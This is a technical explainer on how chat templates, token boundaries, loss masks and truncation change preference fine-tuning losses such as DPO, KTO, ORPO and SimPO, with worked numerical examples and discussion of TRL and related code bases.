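# Chat templates, token boundaries, loss masks and truncation in preference fine-tuning

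## From a preference pair to a number the optimiser can use

Preference fine-tuning trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt, a chosen response that a human or an automatic judge preferred, and a rejected response. Training makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. It usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches the model to reproduce example answers. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model on the pairs and then optimise the language model against its scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train on the pairs directly, without a reward model. Its loss, DPO, is the main example below.

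A dataset stores the pairs as text, but a loss function takes numbers. Several data preparation steps lie between the two, and a mistake in any step can change what the model learns without stopping the training run.

### Tokens and special tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary, each with an integer id. Many vocabularies come from byte-pair encoding, a compression technique that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted to words. The procedure starts from single characters, counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. If "k" followed by "y" were the most common pair, "ky" would enter the vocabulary, and a later round might join "s" and "ky" into "sky". The final vocabulary size is the number of starting characters plus the number of merges.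 Frequent words end up as single tokens, while rare words are split into several.

The tokenizer is the program that applies these merges to new text. Most current tokenizers attach the space before a word to the word, so " blue" and "blue" have different ids. The merges also depend on which characters are next to each other, so splitting a string in two and tokenizing each part separately may give different tokens from tokenizing it whole.

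Special tokens are reserved vocabulary entries that never merge with ordinary text. Generation software stops when the model produces the end-of-sequence (EOS) token. Chat models add others, such as role markers that show who is speaking and an end-of-turn token that closes each message, which in many models is also the EOS token. Padding tokens are filler that makes all the sequences in a batch the same length.

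### One pair, as text and as messages

*DPO Trainer*, a documentation page for Hugging Face's post-training library TRL, gives a pair short enough to work through by hand. The prompt is "The sky is", the chosen response is " blue." and the rejected response is " green.", with a space at the start of each response. The pair can also be given as two full sentences, "The sky is blue." and "The sky is green.", but TRL then has to detect where the shared prompt ends. Hugging Face recommends giving the prompt separately.

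Chat datasets store messages, each with a role and content, instead of plain strings. In the documentation's conversational version, the prompt is a list with one user message, "What color is the sky?", and each response is a list with one assistant message, "It is blue." or "It is green." When the trainer receives data in this form, it applies the model's chat template, the code shipped with the tokenizer that turns a list of messages into a single string.

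### The pipeline in order

The first step is rendering. For the plain-text pair, this means joining the prompt to each response, which gives two sentences. For messages, the chat template also adds the role markers and end-of-turn tokens.

The tokenizer then splits each string into tokens. A typical English tokenizer would split the first sentence into "The", " sky", " is", " blue" and ".", and the second into the same tokens with " green" instead of " blue". The code then appends an EOS token unless the template already includes one, so each sequence has six tokens.

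Truncation shortens any sequence that exceeds a length limit. TRL's default limit is 1,024 tokens and its default mode is keep_start, which keeps the beginning, so the two short sentences are unchanged. Padding comes next. If another sequence in the same batch has eight tokens, each sentence needs two padding tokens. Hugging Face requires custom batching code to truncate before it pads, because the trainer does not truncate afterwards. If the tokenizer has no padding token, TRL pads with the EOS token, so the same id can mark either a real ending or padding.

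The loss mask separates what counts from what does not. It is a list of zeros and ones, one per token, with ones on the response and zeros on the prompt and the padding. (Many libraries write the zeros as the label -100, and many build the mask earlier, while the code still knows where the prompt ended.) With the padding on the right, the two sequences look like this:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
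|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen sequence | "The" | " sky" | " is" | " blue" | "." | EOS | padding | padding |
| Rejected sequence | "The" | " sky" | " is" | " green" | "." | EOS | padding | padding |
| Loss mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The model now processes both sequences. At each position it outputs a probability for every vocabulary entry as the next token, so the probability of " blue" comes from the output at " is", one position earlier. The code takes the logarithm of each response token's probability and adds the logarithms up. This sum is the response log-probability:

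$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $|y|$ the number of response tokens that the mask keeps, $y_t$ the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ the response tokens before it, and $\pi_\theta$ the model with trainable parameters $\theta$. The formula assumes a clean split between $x$ and $y$, which in code is set by the mask.

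Suppose that partway through training the model gives " blue" a probability of 0.50 and " green" 0.01, and that in both sentences it gives the full stop 0.50 and the EOS token 0.80. The chosen response then has a log-probability of −1.61 and the rejected one −5.52.

### The DPO loss

DPO compares these sums with the sums from a second model, the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy that is usually the checkpoint from which training started. A response's log-ratio $\rho$ is its log-probability under the trained model minus that under the reference model:

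$$\rho(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The loss for one pair is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. Training minimises the average of this loss over the pairs in the dataset. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the trained model may drift from the reference, and Rafailov and colleagues set it to 0.1 by default. Multiplied by $\beta$, the log-ratio is DPO's implicit reward.

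In the running example, suppose the reference model gives " blue" 0.40 and " green" 0.02, with the other probabilities unchanged. The log-ratios are then 0.22 for the chosen response and −0.69 for the rejected one. Their difference is 0.92, multiplying it by $\beta$ gives 0.092, and the loss is 0.648. At the start of training the two models were identical, so both log-ratios were zero and the loss was $\log 2$, or 0.693.

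The formula comes out of the RLHF objective. That objective rewards high-scoring responses and penalises distance from the reference model, and its best solution has a closed form. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

where $\pi_r$ is the best model for the reward $r$. The last term is intractable, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons, derives the probability of a preference from the difference between two rewards, and in that difference $Z(x)$ cancels. The cancellation assumes that both responses follow the same prompt. If data preparation gives them different prompt tokens, the two $Z$ terms need not be equal and the derivation no longer covers the pair.

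Rafailov and colleagues write the gradient as a step that raises $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ and lowers $\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$. Both changes share one weight, which is $\beta$ times $\sigma$ of the rejected response's implicit reward minus the chosen one's. This $\sigma$ term starts at 0.5 and has fallen to 0.48 in the example. It is large when the rejected response has the higher implicit reward, and without it the model can degenerate. Each log-probability is a sum over the tokens that the mask keeps, so the step acts on all of them, and a stray marker inside the mask gets the same weight as " blue".

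### Other losses on the same probabilities

A paired loss, such as DPO, depends only on the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. A length-normalised loss divides each response's log-probability by the number of tokens counted, which DPO does not do.

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trains on single responses labelled desirable or undesirable, so it needs no pairs. Its loss is based on a model of human utility from behavioural economics. For a desirable response, the loss falls as $\sigma(\beta(r - z_0))$ rises, where $r$ is the log-ratio and $z_0$ is a reference point shared by the batch; for an undesirable one, the sign inside $\sigma$ flips. To estimate $z_0$, the code joins each prompt to another example's response, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched sequences and sets a negative result to zero. The mismatched sequences aren't in the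 dataset, but they go through the same data preparation. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* also accepts paired data and splits each pair into two labelled examples.

*ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) combines SFT and preference learning in one loss with no reference model. The first term is the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen response. The second, the odds-ratio term, averages the log-probability over the response tokens, converts the average back to a probability $p$, and compares the odds $p/(1-p)$ of the two responses. In the example the odds are 1.41 for " blue." and 0.19 for " green.". Only the odds-ratio term is paired, since the SFT term does not use the rejected response.

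SimPO (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) is both paired and length-normalised, and it too needs no reference model. It scores each response by its average log-probability times $\beta$ and requires the chosen score to exceed the rejected one by a margin $\gamma$. It uses an average because a sum drops with every added token, which puts long responses at a disadvantage. Meng, Xia and Chen recommend a $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5 and a $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5, which are on a different scale from DPO's constants. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the example pair has a loss of 0.18.

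In Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the usual RLHF algorithm, the model generates a response and a reward model scores it. For each token, PPO then divides the probability under the current model by the probability under the previous step's model. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) multiplies this ratio by the advantage, an estimate of the benefit of producing that token, and clips the ratio near 1 so that one update gains nothing by moving the ratio further. Ethayarajh and colleagues also ran an offline version on stored pairs, with a reward of +1 for chosen responses and −1 for rejected ones, and with the reference model in place of the previous step's model. This version performed as well as DPO on every model they tested except the largest, Llama-30B.

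| Loss | Paired | Length-normalised | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | yes | no | yes |
| KTO | no | no | yes |
| ORPO | odds-ratio term only | yes | no |
| SimPO | yes | yes | no |
| PPO | no | no, one ratio per token | yes, usually as a penalty in the reward |

### The code bases

Most of the evidence on data-preparation errors comes from three code bases: the original DPO repository, HALOs and TRL. The README of the DPO repository, *direct preference optimization*, describes a reference implementation that runs SFT and then preference learning, and works with any causal language model in Hugging Face's format.

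HALOs is the code released with the KTO paper. The name stands for human-aware loss functions, the family in which Ethayarajh and colleagues place DPO, KTO and PPO. An early README, ContextualAI's *Human-Aware Loss Functions (HALOs)*, says the code draws on the DPO repository and keeps many of its design choices. The developers made data loading and trainers more modular and added more losses. In that version, a configuration file set a prefix and a suffix for each speaker, and these four strings determined how a dialogue looked as text. The later README, *Human-Centered Loss Functions (HALOs)*, says the code has been significantly revised and that the original is in a legacy branch. An observation about HALOs may therefore hold for only one version, and an observation about its early tokenizing code may also apply to the DPO repository.

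TRL has by far the widest reach of the three. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), the announcement of the March release, reports more than 75 training methods and three million downloads a month. Unsloth and Axolotl, two popular fine-tuning tools, build directly on TRL's trainers, so a change to a TRL default also reaches their users. TRL's developers prefer duplicated code to shared classes, so the DPO and KTO trainers each have their own code for assembling batches. The developers try to keep the copies similar, but a fix to one trainer is not automatically applied to the other.

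### Why the errors are silent

The short DPO loss function in Rafailov and colleagues' appendix takes each sequence's log-probability under the trained model and under the reference model, the indices that match chosen with rejected responses, and $\beta$. It does not take the tokens themselves, so nothing in it shows whether −5.52 is the log-probability of " green." with its EOS token, of " green." without it, or of half the prompt.

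The earlier steps are hardly stricter. A program stops if a token id is outside the vocabulary or if two arrays have incompatible shapes, but the model assigns a probability to any list of valid ids, so a loss and a gradient can be computed. Even another model's tokenizer could be used without causing an error, as long as its ids stayed in range. Image data is a partial exception, since Hugging Face warns that truncation can remove image tokens and cause errors during training.

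The training curves also reveal little about whether the tokens are correct. DPO starts at a loss of 0.693 on both correct and garbled tokens, because the policy and reference model initially agree on both. The optimiser then widens the reward gap between the two sequences it receives. If they differ in any consistent way, the loss can fall while the reward margin and accuracy rise. Hugging Face acknowledges in the TRL announcement that people often judge a run by such curves, and plans to add automatic warnings. Its sample warnings cover memory use, collapsed reward variation and clipping, but not the tokens.

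An error's effect on the loss depends first on whether it affects both responses of a pair or only one. A template that drops the system message removes it from the prompt that both responses share, and a script that omits the EOS token omits it from both. Other errors are one-sided. When only the chosen response exceeds the length limit, truncation removes its end, including the EOS token, and creates a difference between the responses that no judge considered. A tokenizer can also merge the last characters of the prompt with the start of only one response. A paired loss subtracts one response's score from the other's, so an equal amount added to both cancels, but a one-sided error remains in full. Even an error that affects both responses may not cancel completely. The probability of an EOS token depends on all the text before it, so omitting the token can change the score of a response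 ending in " blue." by a different amount than one ending in " green."

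## Masking the prompt: when it changes the loss and when it does not

Including prompt tokens in the loss by mistake does no harm in plain DPO, because the prompt adds the same amount to both responses' scores, and the two amounts cancel. The mistake can do harm in most other losses. In a length-normalised loss, for example, it can halve the measured difference between the responses.

### Building the mask

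The loss mask for "The sky is blue." is 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, with the zeros on the prompt. Because each output of the model predicts the next token, the outputs are one position out of step with this list. The code therefore drops the last output, which predicts a token beyond the end of the sequence. It also drops the first token, which no output predicts, together with that token's mask entry. Six tokens leave five predictions:

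| Output at | Token it predicts | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| "The" | " sky" | 0 |
| " sky" | " is" | 0 |
| " is" | " blue" | 1 |
| " blue" | "." | 1 |
| "." | EOS | 1 |

If the code shifts the tokens but drops the last mask entry instead of the first, the mask column becomes 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, and " blue" is left out of the loss. In this pair, " blue" and " green" are the only tokens that differ. If the model gives the full stop and the EOS token the same probabilities in both sentences, as it did in the earlier example, the two scores are equal and the DPO loss is 0.693 however strongly the model prefers " blue". A longer response loses only its first token, so the error is harder to notice. If padding follows the response, the misaligned mask also includes the first padding token in the loss. When the padding token is EOS, the model is trained on a second EOS token after the one that ends the response.

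A mask that is one position early includes the last prompt token and omits the EOS token. If the code doesn't shift anything, it scores each output against the input token at the same position, so the sum measures how likely the model is to repeat its input.

### Why an unmasked prompt cancels in DPO

Without a mask on the prompt, the code sums the log-probabilities of the whole sequence. That sum has two parts:

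$$\log \pi_\theta(x, y) = \log \pi_\theta(x) + \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The reference model's sum splits in the same way, so the log-ratio of the whole sequence is $\rho(x) + \rho(y)$, where $\rho(x)$ is the log-ratio of the prompt. DPO takes the difference between the two sequences:

$$[\rho(x) + \rho(y_w)] - [\rho(x) + \rho(y_l)] = \rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)$$

With a correct mask, DPO computes the right-hand side. The equality holds for any parameter values, so the gradients are also equal and the optimiser takes the same step.

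Suppose a prompt has a log-probability of −40 under the trained model and −42 under the reference model. The corresponding log-probabilities are −30 and −32 for the chosen response, and −25 and −24 for the rejected response. The log-ratios are then 2 for the prompt, 2 for the chosen response and −1 for the rejected one. With the prompt masked, the difference between the response log-ratios is 2 − (−1) = 3, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.3) \approx 0.554$. Without the mask, the prompt adds 2 to both log-ratios, making them 4 and 1, so the difference and the loss stay the same.

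Leaving the prompt unmasked does change some of the logged figures. Hugging Face's trainer records the average implicit reward of the chosen and the rejected responses separately. In this example, the chosen average would rise from 0.2 to 0.4 and the rejected average from −0.1 to 0.1, while the reward margin would stay at 0.3.

The same algebra removes any identical opening of the two responses. Let both begin with the tokens $c$, after which the chosen response continues with $u_w$ and the rejected one with $u_l$. The log-ratio of $c$ given the prompt appears once on each side, so

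$$\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l) = \rho(u_w \mid x, c) - \rho(u_l \mid x, c)$$

If both responses start with "It is", the DPO loss is the same whether those words count as prompt or as response. If truncation leaves two identical responses, all their log-probabilities cancel and the pair contributes no gradient.

For structured JSON records, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) derive token by token in *TAB-PO* that the gradients cancel exactly for all tokens before the first position at which the two responses differ or one of them ends. They regard this as a weakness as well as a convenience, because DPO gives no training signal on a correct token in the shared opening, even if the model assigns it a low probability. After the first difference, even identical tokens may not cancel, because their contexts differ. For example, a closing bracket after the right label will generally have a different probability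 and gradient from one after the wrong label.

### The conditions

The derivation is valid only for a causal model, in which a token's probability depends only on the tokens before it. Otherwise the response could change the probability of the prompt. Hugging Face's trainer accepts only causal models, so this condition is normally met.

The two sequences must also contain the same prompt tokens. They will not if one token covers the end of the prompt and the start of one response (a boundary merge), or if truncation from the left removes more of the prompt from the longer sequence. A mask does not fully fix either error, because the two responses still follow different contexts.

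Finally, dropout has to be off. Dropout disables random parts of the network during training, with a separate draw for each sequence. Two copies of the same prompt might then get log-probabilities of −40.3 and −39.7, which would add an error of −0.6 to a true difference of 3. Masking the prompt would remove that error, but not the noise in the responses. Hugging Face disables dropout in both models by default.

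Several options in the same trainer undo the cancellation even when all these conditions hold. One, `sigmoid_norm`, divides each response's score by the number of unmasked tokens. Another weights each pair by the trained model's length-normalised probabilities, so counting the prompt could change the weight even though it doesn't change the difference.

Whether masking the prompt changes the loss also depends, less obviously, on the choice of divergence, the measure of distance between the trained model and the reference model. The usual choice scores a response by the logarithm of its probability ratio, which turns the prompt's factor into a term that cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Under the forward KL divergence, the score is instead minus the inverse of the ratio, so an unmasked prompt multiplies both scores by a factor that subtraction does not remove. In the example,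 including the prompt would shrink the difference, before multiplying by $\beta$, from 2.58 to 0.35.

### The other losses

To work out the effect on length-normalised losses, suppose the prompt has 20 tokens, the chosen response 30 and the rejected response 10, with the same log-probabilities as before.

| Quantity | Prompt masked | Prompt counted |
|---|---|---|
| DPO: loss | 0.554 | 0.554 |
| KTO: log-ratio of the chosen response | 2 | 4 |
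| KTO: log-ratio of the rejected response | −1 | 1 |
| SimPO: difference of average log-probabilities | 1.5 | 0.77 |
| ORPO: logarithm of the odds ratio | 1.87 | 0.93 |
| IPO with averages: difference of average log-ratios | 0.167 | 0.047 |
| Supervised term: average loss per token | 1.0 | 1.4 |

**SimPO.** With the mask, the average log-probabilities are −1 for the chosen response and −2.5 for the rejected one. Including the prompt tokens, which average −2, changes these to −1.4 and −2.17. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the loss rises from 0.13 to 0.46. A longer prompt brings the two averages closer together. With 1,000 prompt tokens at the same average, they would differ by only 0.03, below the target margin of $\gamma/\beta = 0.5$.

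The prompt also no longer cancels in the gradient, because each prompt token has a weight of 1/50 in the chosen score and 1/30 in the rejected score. Training therefore lowers the probability of the prompt when the chosen response is longer and raises it when the chosen response is shorter. The size of this effect depends on response length, which is unrelated to the prompt's content.

**ORPO.** The odds-ratio term also starts from averages, and the logarithm of the odds ratio roughly halves. A trainer can compute the SFT term from different labels from those used for the odds, and those labels may include the prompt. The model then also learns to write prompts. In the example, 20 of the 50 tokens in the SFT term would be prompt tokens, and their contribution would not cancel because this term has no rejected counterpart. Anyone using ORPO should check the labels the code passes to each term.

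**KTO.** Here the reference point $z_0$ offers partial protection, because the mismatched sequences behind it contain each prompt of the batch once. If the code leaves the prompt unmasked there as well, $z_0$ rises by the average prompt log-ratio of the batch, $\bar p$, provided that the estimate is positive both before and after. An example with response log-ratio $r$ and prompt log-ratio $p$ then has

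$$(r + p) - (z_0 + \bar p) = (r - z_0) + (p - \bar p)$$

Only the difference between a prompt's log-ratio and the batch average affects the value of the loss. If every prompt had a log-ratio of 2, including the prompts would not change that value. It would still change the gradient, because Ethayarajh and colleagues treat $z_0$ as a constant when they compute the gradient. Training therefore raises a prompt's probability when the response is desirable and lowers it when the response is undesirable. These effects nearly cancel when the two responses come from the same preference pair. But Hugging Face notes that some users train KTO on only desirable or only undesirable examples. Every example then pushes its prompt's probability in the same direction.

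The protection disappears if the mismatched sequences have a correct mask and the real ones do not. It is also absent with apo_zero_unpaired, an alternative loss in TRL's KTO trainer that has no reference point. In the example, with that loss and $\beta = 0.1$, counting the prompt lowers the loss on the chosen response from 0.450 to 0.401 and raises the loss on the rejected one from 0.475 to 0.525.

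**IPO** is a variant of DPO that replaces the log-sigmoid with a squared distance. It pushes the difference between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target, which is 5 when the regularisation constant is 0.1. If the code sums over tokens, the difference is 3 with or without the mask. If it averages over tokens, removing the mask lowers the difference from 0.167 to 0.047. DPO's `sigmoid_norm` option uses the same averages and has the same problem.

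In ordinary PPO, the model did not choose the prompt tokens, so assigning them an advantage is meaningless, and there is no second sequence to cancel its effect. The offline version that Ethayarajh and colleagues ran on stored pairs is closer to DPO. If every token of the chosen sequence has an advantage of +1, every token of the rejected one has −1, and the code sums over tokens, the two gradients from a shared prompt token cancel while its probability ratio is inside the clipping range. Outside that range, clipping removes one of the gradients, and the other moves the ratio back toward the range.

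**DPO with a supervised term.** Practitioners sometimes add the SFT loss on the chosen response to DPO, which stops that response's probability from falling. The prompt's log-probability still cancels in the DPO term but not in the SFT term. Hugging Face gives a recipe for Mixed Preference Optimization, which combines DPO at a weight of 0.8, a classifier loss at 0.2 and the SFT loss at 1.0. The classifier loss maps chosen responses to 1 and rejected ones to 0, so it also depends on each response's own score. A masking error that was harmless under plain DPO would cause the script to train on prompts once someone switched to this recipe.

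### Conversations of several turns

In most preference data for chat, the two responses are alternative final messages in the same conversation. Everything before them is the prompt, including the assistant's earlier replies. The annotator compared only the final messages, so the mask should be zero on all earlier messages.

Many supervised training tools instead count every assistant message in the loss. One way to build a mask for this is to use generation markers, a pair of instructions in the chat template that enclose the assistant's text. The markers add nothing to the rendered string, but they let the tokenizer record which part came from the assistant and return a mask with ones on the matching tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* describes a function that supplies a patched template for models whose own template lacks the markers, with support for Llama 3, Gemma, Qwen3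 and more than a dozen other families. The patched templates are also prefix-preserving, so code can find where a message starts by rendering the messages before it.

If a preference script uses this assistant mask unchanged, it counts the earlier replies as part of both responses. In DPO, the log-probabilities of those replies cancel because both sequences share them. They don't cancel in SimPO, ORPO or KTO, so the script has to limit the mask to tokens in the response itself. If the end-of-turn token comes after the closing marker, the mask also excludes it and the model isn't trained to produce it.

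In some datasets, the two conversations in a pair diverge early, and each response contains several assistant and user messages. The model will never have to produce the later user messages. However, they come after the first difference, so their terms in the loss do not cancel even in DPO, and an identical "Thanks, and what about Tuesday?" in both branches still affects the gradient.

### Tool results inside a response

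Tool use makes the same problem worse. When a model calls a tool, such as a calculator, a program runs the call and inserts the result, and the model continues from there. Hugging Face's DPO trainer accepts both the calls and the results inside the chosen and rejected responses, but only the calls belong in the loss, because the model doesn't write the results.

Hugging Face's documentation illustrates the format with the question "What is 2 * 3?" and a multiplication tool. Suppose the chosen response calls the tool with 2 and 3 and gets 6, and the rejected response calls it with 2 and 4 and gets 8. Without a mask on the results, DPO raises the probability of "6" after the first call and lowers the probability of "8" after the second. It therefore penalizes a token that the calculator wrote, even though 8 is the correct result of that call and the mistake was in the arguments. It also trains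 the model to predict tool results, which the model should wait for. Real results, such as a web page or a file, are often much longer and could contribute more to the sum than the model's own text.

Generation markers let a script exclude tool results from the loss if the template places the markers around assistant text only. In the Qwen3 format that Hugging Face shows, the tool result is in a turn labelled as the user's, so it falls outside the assistant text. The script can multiply the assistant mask by the response mask, which leaves ones only on response tokens that the model wrote.

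### Masks that remove part of the response

Researchers have also masked response tokens on purpose. In DPO, the loss terms for an opening shared by the chosen and rejected responses cancel, so such a mask can change the loss only if it covers tokens at or after the point where the responses first differ.

Code offers the clearest test. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment with Fill-In-the-Middle for Enhancing Code Generation*, show two 17-line programs that differ only in line 16, where one computes an area incorrectly. Line 17 is correct in both. DPO nevertheless treats line 17 as part of the rejected response and discourages the model from writing it after the faulty line. To avoid this, they cut a block, such as a loop or a function, out of a correct program, had the model generate five replacements, and used test cases to sort the replacements into correct and incorrect ones.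 Only the replaced block counted in the loss. They then put the surrounding code back into the loss and compared the results on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The figures are the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt:

| Tokens in the loss | HumanEval | MBPP | APPS | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced block only | 75.6 | 75.7 | 9.9 | 10.8 |
| Block and the code after it | 77.4 | 75.4 | 9.8 | 8.2 |
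| Block and the code on both sides | 76.2 | 74.9 | 9.7 | 8.1 |

The code before the block is a shared opening, so adding it to the loss should change nothing. The gap between the last two rows, 1.2 points on HumanEval and 0.1 on LiveCodeBench, is therefore a rough measure of noise. By that measure, the 2.6-point drop on LiveCodeBench looks real, but it is the only clear one, and the mask made the HumanEval result slightly worse. The test may understate the effect because Ren and colleagues put about half of the training examples in a fill-in format that places the later code before the missing block. In that format, the later code is also part of the shared opening and cancels.

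JSON records are similar, with a few decisive labels among many brackets and field names. Fodeh and colleagues found that the tokens that determine whether a record is correct make up 20.0% of the total in PV-Miner, a dataset of messages between patients and clinicians, and 13.4% in SciERC, a dataset of scientific abstracts. They call the effect of the remaining tokens gradient dilution. They also point out that DPO can widen the difference between two responses while the probability of a correct label falls, as long as other tokens compensate.

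Their method, TAB-PO, keeps the DPO loss on all response tokens and adds an SFT-style term on chosen-response tokens whose probability under the model is below a threshold (0.87 in their reference setting). On the detailed labels of PV-Miner, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters had an F1 score of 69.64 after SFT, 70.68 after DPO and 78.08 after TAB-PO. Giving the decisive tokens a higher weight in the sums, which is a soft version of a mask, raised the score to 79.58, so most of the gain came from the added term. Because that term is unpaired, it depends on a correct prompt mask. If the prompt were included, the term would also apply to the many prompt tokens with low probability.

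A mask can also depend on token type. In *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) counted the tokens in 4,000 preference pairs and removed from the loss every type that made up more than 0.2% of the total. These were about 50 types, mainly words such as "the" and "of", punctuation and line breaks. They stay in the model's context. The paper argues that these tokens carry little information about preference. A frozen reward model matched the human label 51.7% of the time, close to chance, when given only the frequent tokens of two responses, and 61.4% of the time when given only the others.

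On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a stronger model judges the answers, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 50.43% with DPO to 53.06% with the mask for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and from 49.72% to 52.78% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The ablations make this gain harder to interpret. Masking about 25 types gave 48.15% and masking about 100 gave 42.70%, both worse than no mask, so the benefit depends on choosing a threshold within a narrow range. Masking 50 random types gave 50.18%, but this is a weak control because they cover very little text. Saini and colleagues count about 21,000 random types needed to cover as many tokens as the frequent ones. Their lists of frequent types also include the token that ends a response, so the mask removes DPO's direct signal about when to stop.

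In models that produce both speech and text, the audio tokens are a natural candidate for masking. In *Step-Audio-AQAA* (2025), StepFun's Step-Audio team trained a 130-billion-parameter model that alternates between 10 text tokens and 15 audio tokens. After DPO on all tokens, the speech and the text did not always match. The team suspected that DPO had damaged the model's ability to produce audio tokens, and in later runs masked them from the loss, which removes at least 60% of such a response. They did not publish a comparison with and without the mask. The final model also provides little evidence of the mask's effect, because it is a weighted average of three models in which the DPO model has a weight of one eleventh.

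The simplest deliberate mask is based on token position. The ld_alpha option in Hugging Face's DPO trainer reduces the weight of the longer response's tokens past the length of the shorter one, and a value of 0 masks them. In the worked example, a value of 0 would keep the first 10 of the chosen response's 30 tokens and mask the other 20, including the EOS token.

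## Rendering messages with a chat template

Building a loss mask requires knowing where the response starts. In chat data, this depends on the chat template, which adds text around each message and so also determines which tokens come just before the first word of the response. A wrong or misapplied template usually still produces a readable string that the model can score.

### One conversation in two formats

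A chat template is a short piece of code in Jinja, a language for generating text from data. Hugging Face's *Chat Templates*, part of the TRL documentation, uses the template of Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, a small chat model from Alibaba, as its example. That template produces text in a format called ChatML, while Meta's Llama 3 models use a different format. The table shows the string each template produces from the question "What color is the sky?" and the answer "It is blue."

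| Part of the string | ChatML, as in Qwen2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first message | a default system message, "You are a helpful assistant." | a begin-of-text token |
| Opening of the question | start token, the word "user", one line break | the word "user" between two header tokens, two line breaks |
| Question | as stored | without spaces or line breaks at either end |
| End of the question | end token, one line break | end-of-turn token |
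| Opening of the answer | start token, the word "assistant", one line break | the word "assistant" between two header tokens, two line breaks |
| Answer | as stored | without spaces or line breaks at either end |
| End of the answer | end token, one line break | end-of-turn token |

For a preference pair, the code renders the prompt once with the chosen response and once with the rejected one. In either format, the two strings are identical through "It is" and differ starting at the next word, "blue" or "green".

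### The generation prompt

The markers that open the answer also serve as the generation prompt. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for the Transformers library, warns that if the string stops after the question, the model may continue the user's message, because a chat model only continues text. At inference, the software therefore adds the generation prompt, and the model starts right after it. Some formats don't have one. In Llama 2's format, the answer directly follows the marker that closes the user's message, and asking for a generation prompt has no effect.

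In preference training, the generation prompt is part of the prompt, so its tokens get zeros in the loss mask. A script can get this wrong by leaving out the generation prompt and attaching the bare text "It is blue." to the end of the question. The model then learns its preference at a position where it never starts a response in actual use.

Alternatively, the script may render the whole string correctly but split it too early, so that the tokens that open the assistant's turn count as part of the response. This has the same effect as leaving part of the prompt unmasked, which is harmless in plain DPO but not in SimPO or ORPO.

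The Hugging Face guide's advice to turn the generation prompt off when preparing training data can cause this second mistake, because it is wrong for the separate prompt of a preference pair. The advice is right for a full conversation that ends with the assistant's answer, since the template has already written the opening of the assistant's message and another one would start an empty message.

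### How a library finds the response string

In the Hugging Face forum thread *What is the correct way to parse data for DPO*, a user posted a script that rendered the prompt and the response separately, and asked why TRL's official examples rendered each full conversation in one call.

The results differ because a template treats the first message of any list as the start of a conversation. When the Qwen2 template receives only the assistant's message, it adds the default system message before it, so the joined string has a system message between the question and the answer. The Llama 3 template adds a second begin-of-text token there. The log-probabilities of these inserted tokens cancel in DPO, but the insertions give every response token a context that doesn't occur when the model is used.

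Libraries therefore render the prompt together with the response and subtract the prompt. In TRL code from 2025, written before version 0.20, Hugging Face used these steps:

1. Render the prompt messages, adding the generation prompt.
2. Render the prompt messages followed by the chosen response.
3. Compare the two strings character by character, and keep their common beginning as the prompt.
4. Take the rest of the longer string as the chosen response.
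5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the rejected response, starting from the prompt that step 3 produced.

For the example pair in ChatML, the common beginning is the whole rendered prompt, including the opening of the assistant's turn. The chosen response is "It is blue." plus its end token and line break.

The subtraction is only correct if the full string begins with the rendered prompt. Older TRL code tested for this, and EasyDeL, a training library with a port of that code, has an error message for strings that fail the test. The 2025 code replaced the test with the comparison in step 3, and the developers cite DeepSeek-R1 as the reason in a comment. After this change, a mismatch shortened the prompt instead of stopping the run.

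Hugging Face states only that the current DPO trainer applies the chat template automatically and tokenizes each input, so anyone who needs to know where the installed version splits a pair has to look at a processed example.

### Thinking tags in the generation prompt

Reasoning models write intermediate steps between an opening and a closing think tag before they answer. Some templates put the opening tag in the generation prompt, which forces the model to start reasoning. The templates for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, an earlier Qwen reasoning model, both do this.

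DeepSeek-R1's template also deletes the reasoning from finished assistant messages to save space in later turns. The rendered prompt ends with an opening think tag, but the rendered full conversation has the answer in that place, so their shared prefix stops before the tag. The 2025 code then trains the model on answers that directly follow the assistant marker, although at inference the model always starts inside a thinking block. If two responses differ only in their reasoning, the template makes them identical and the pair produces no gradient.

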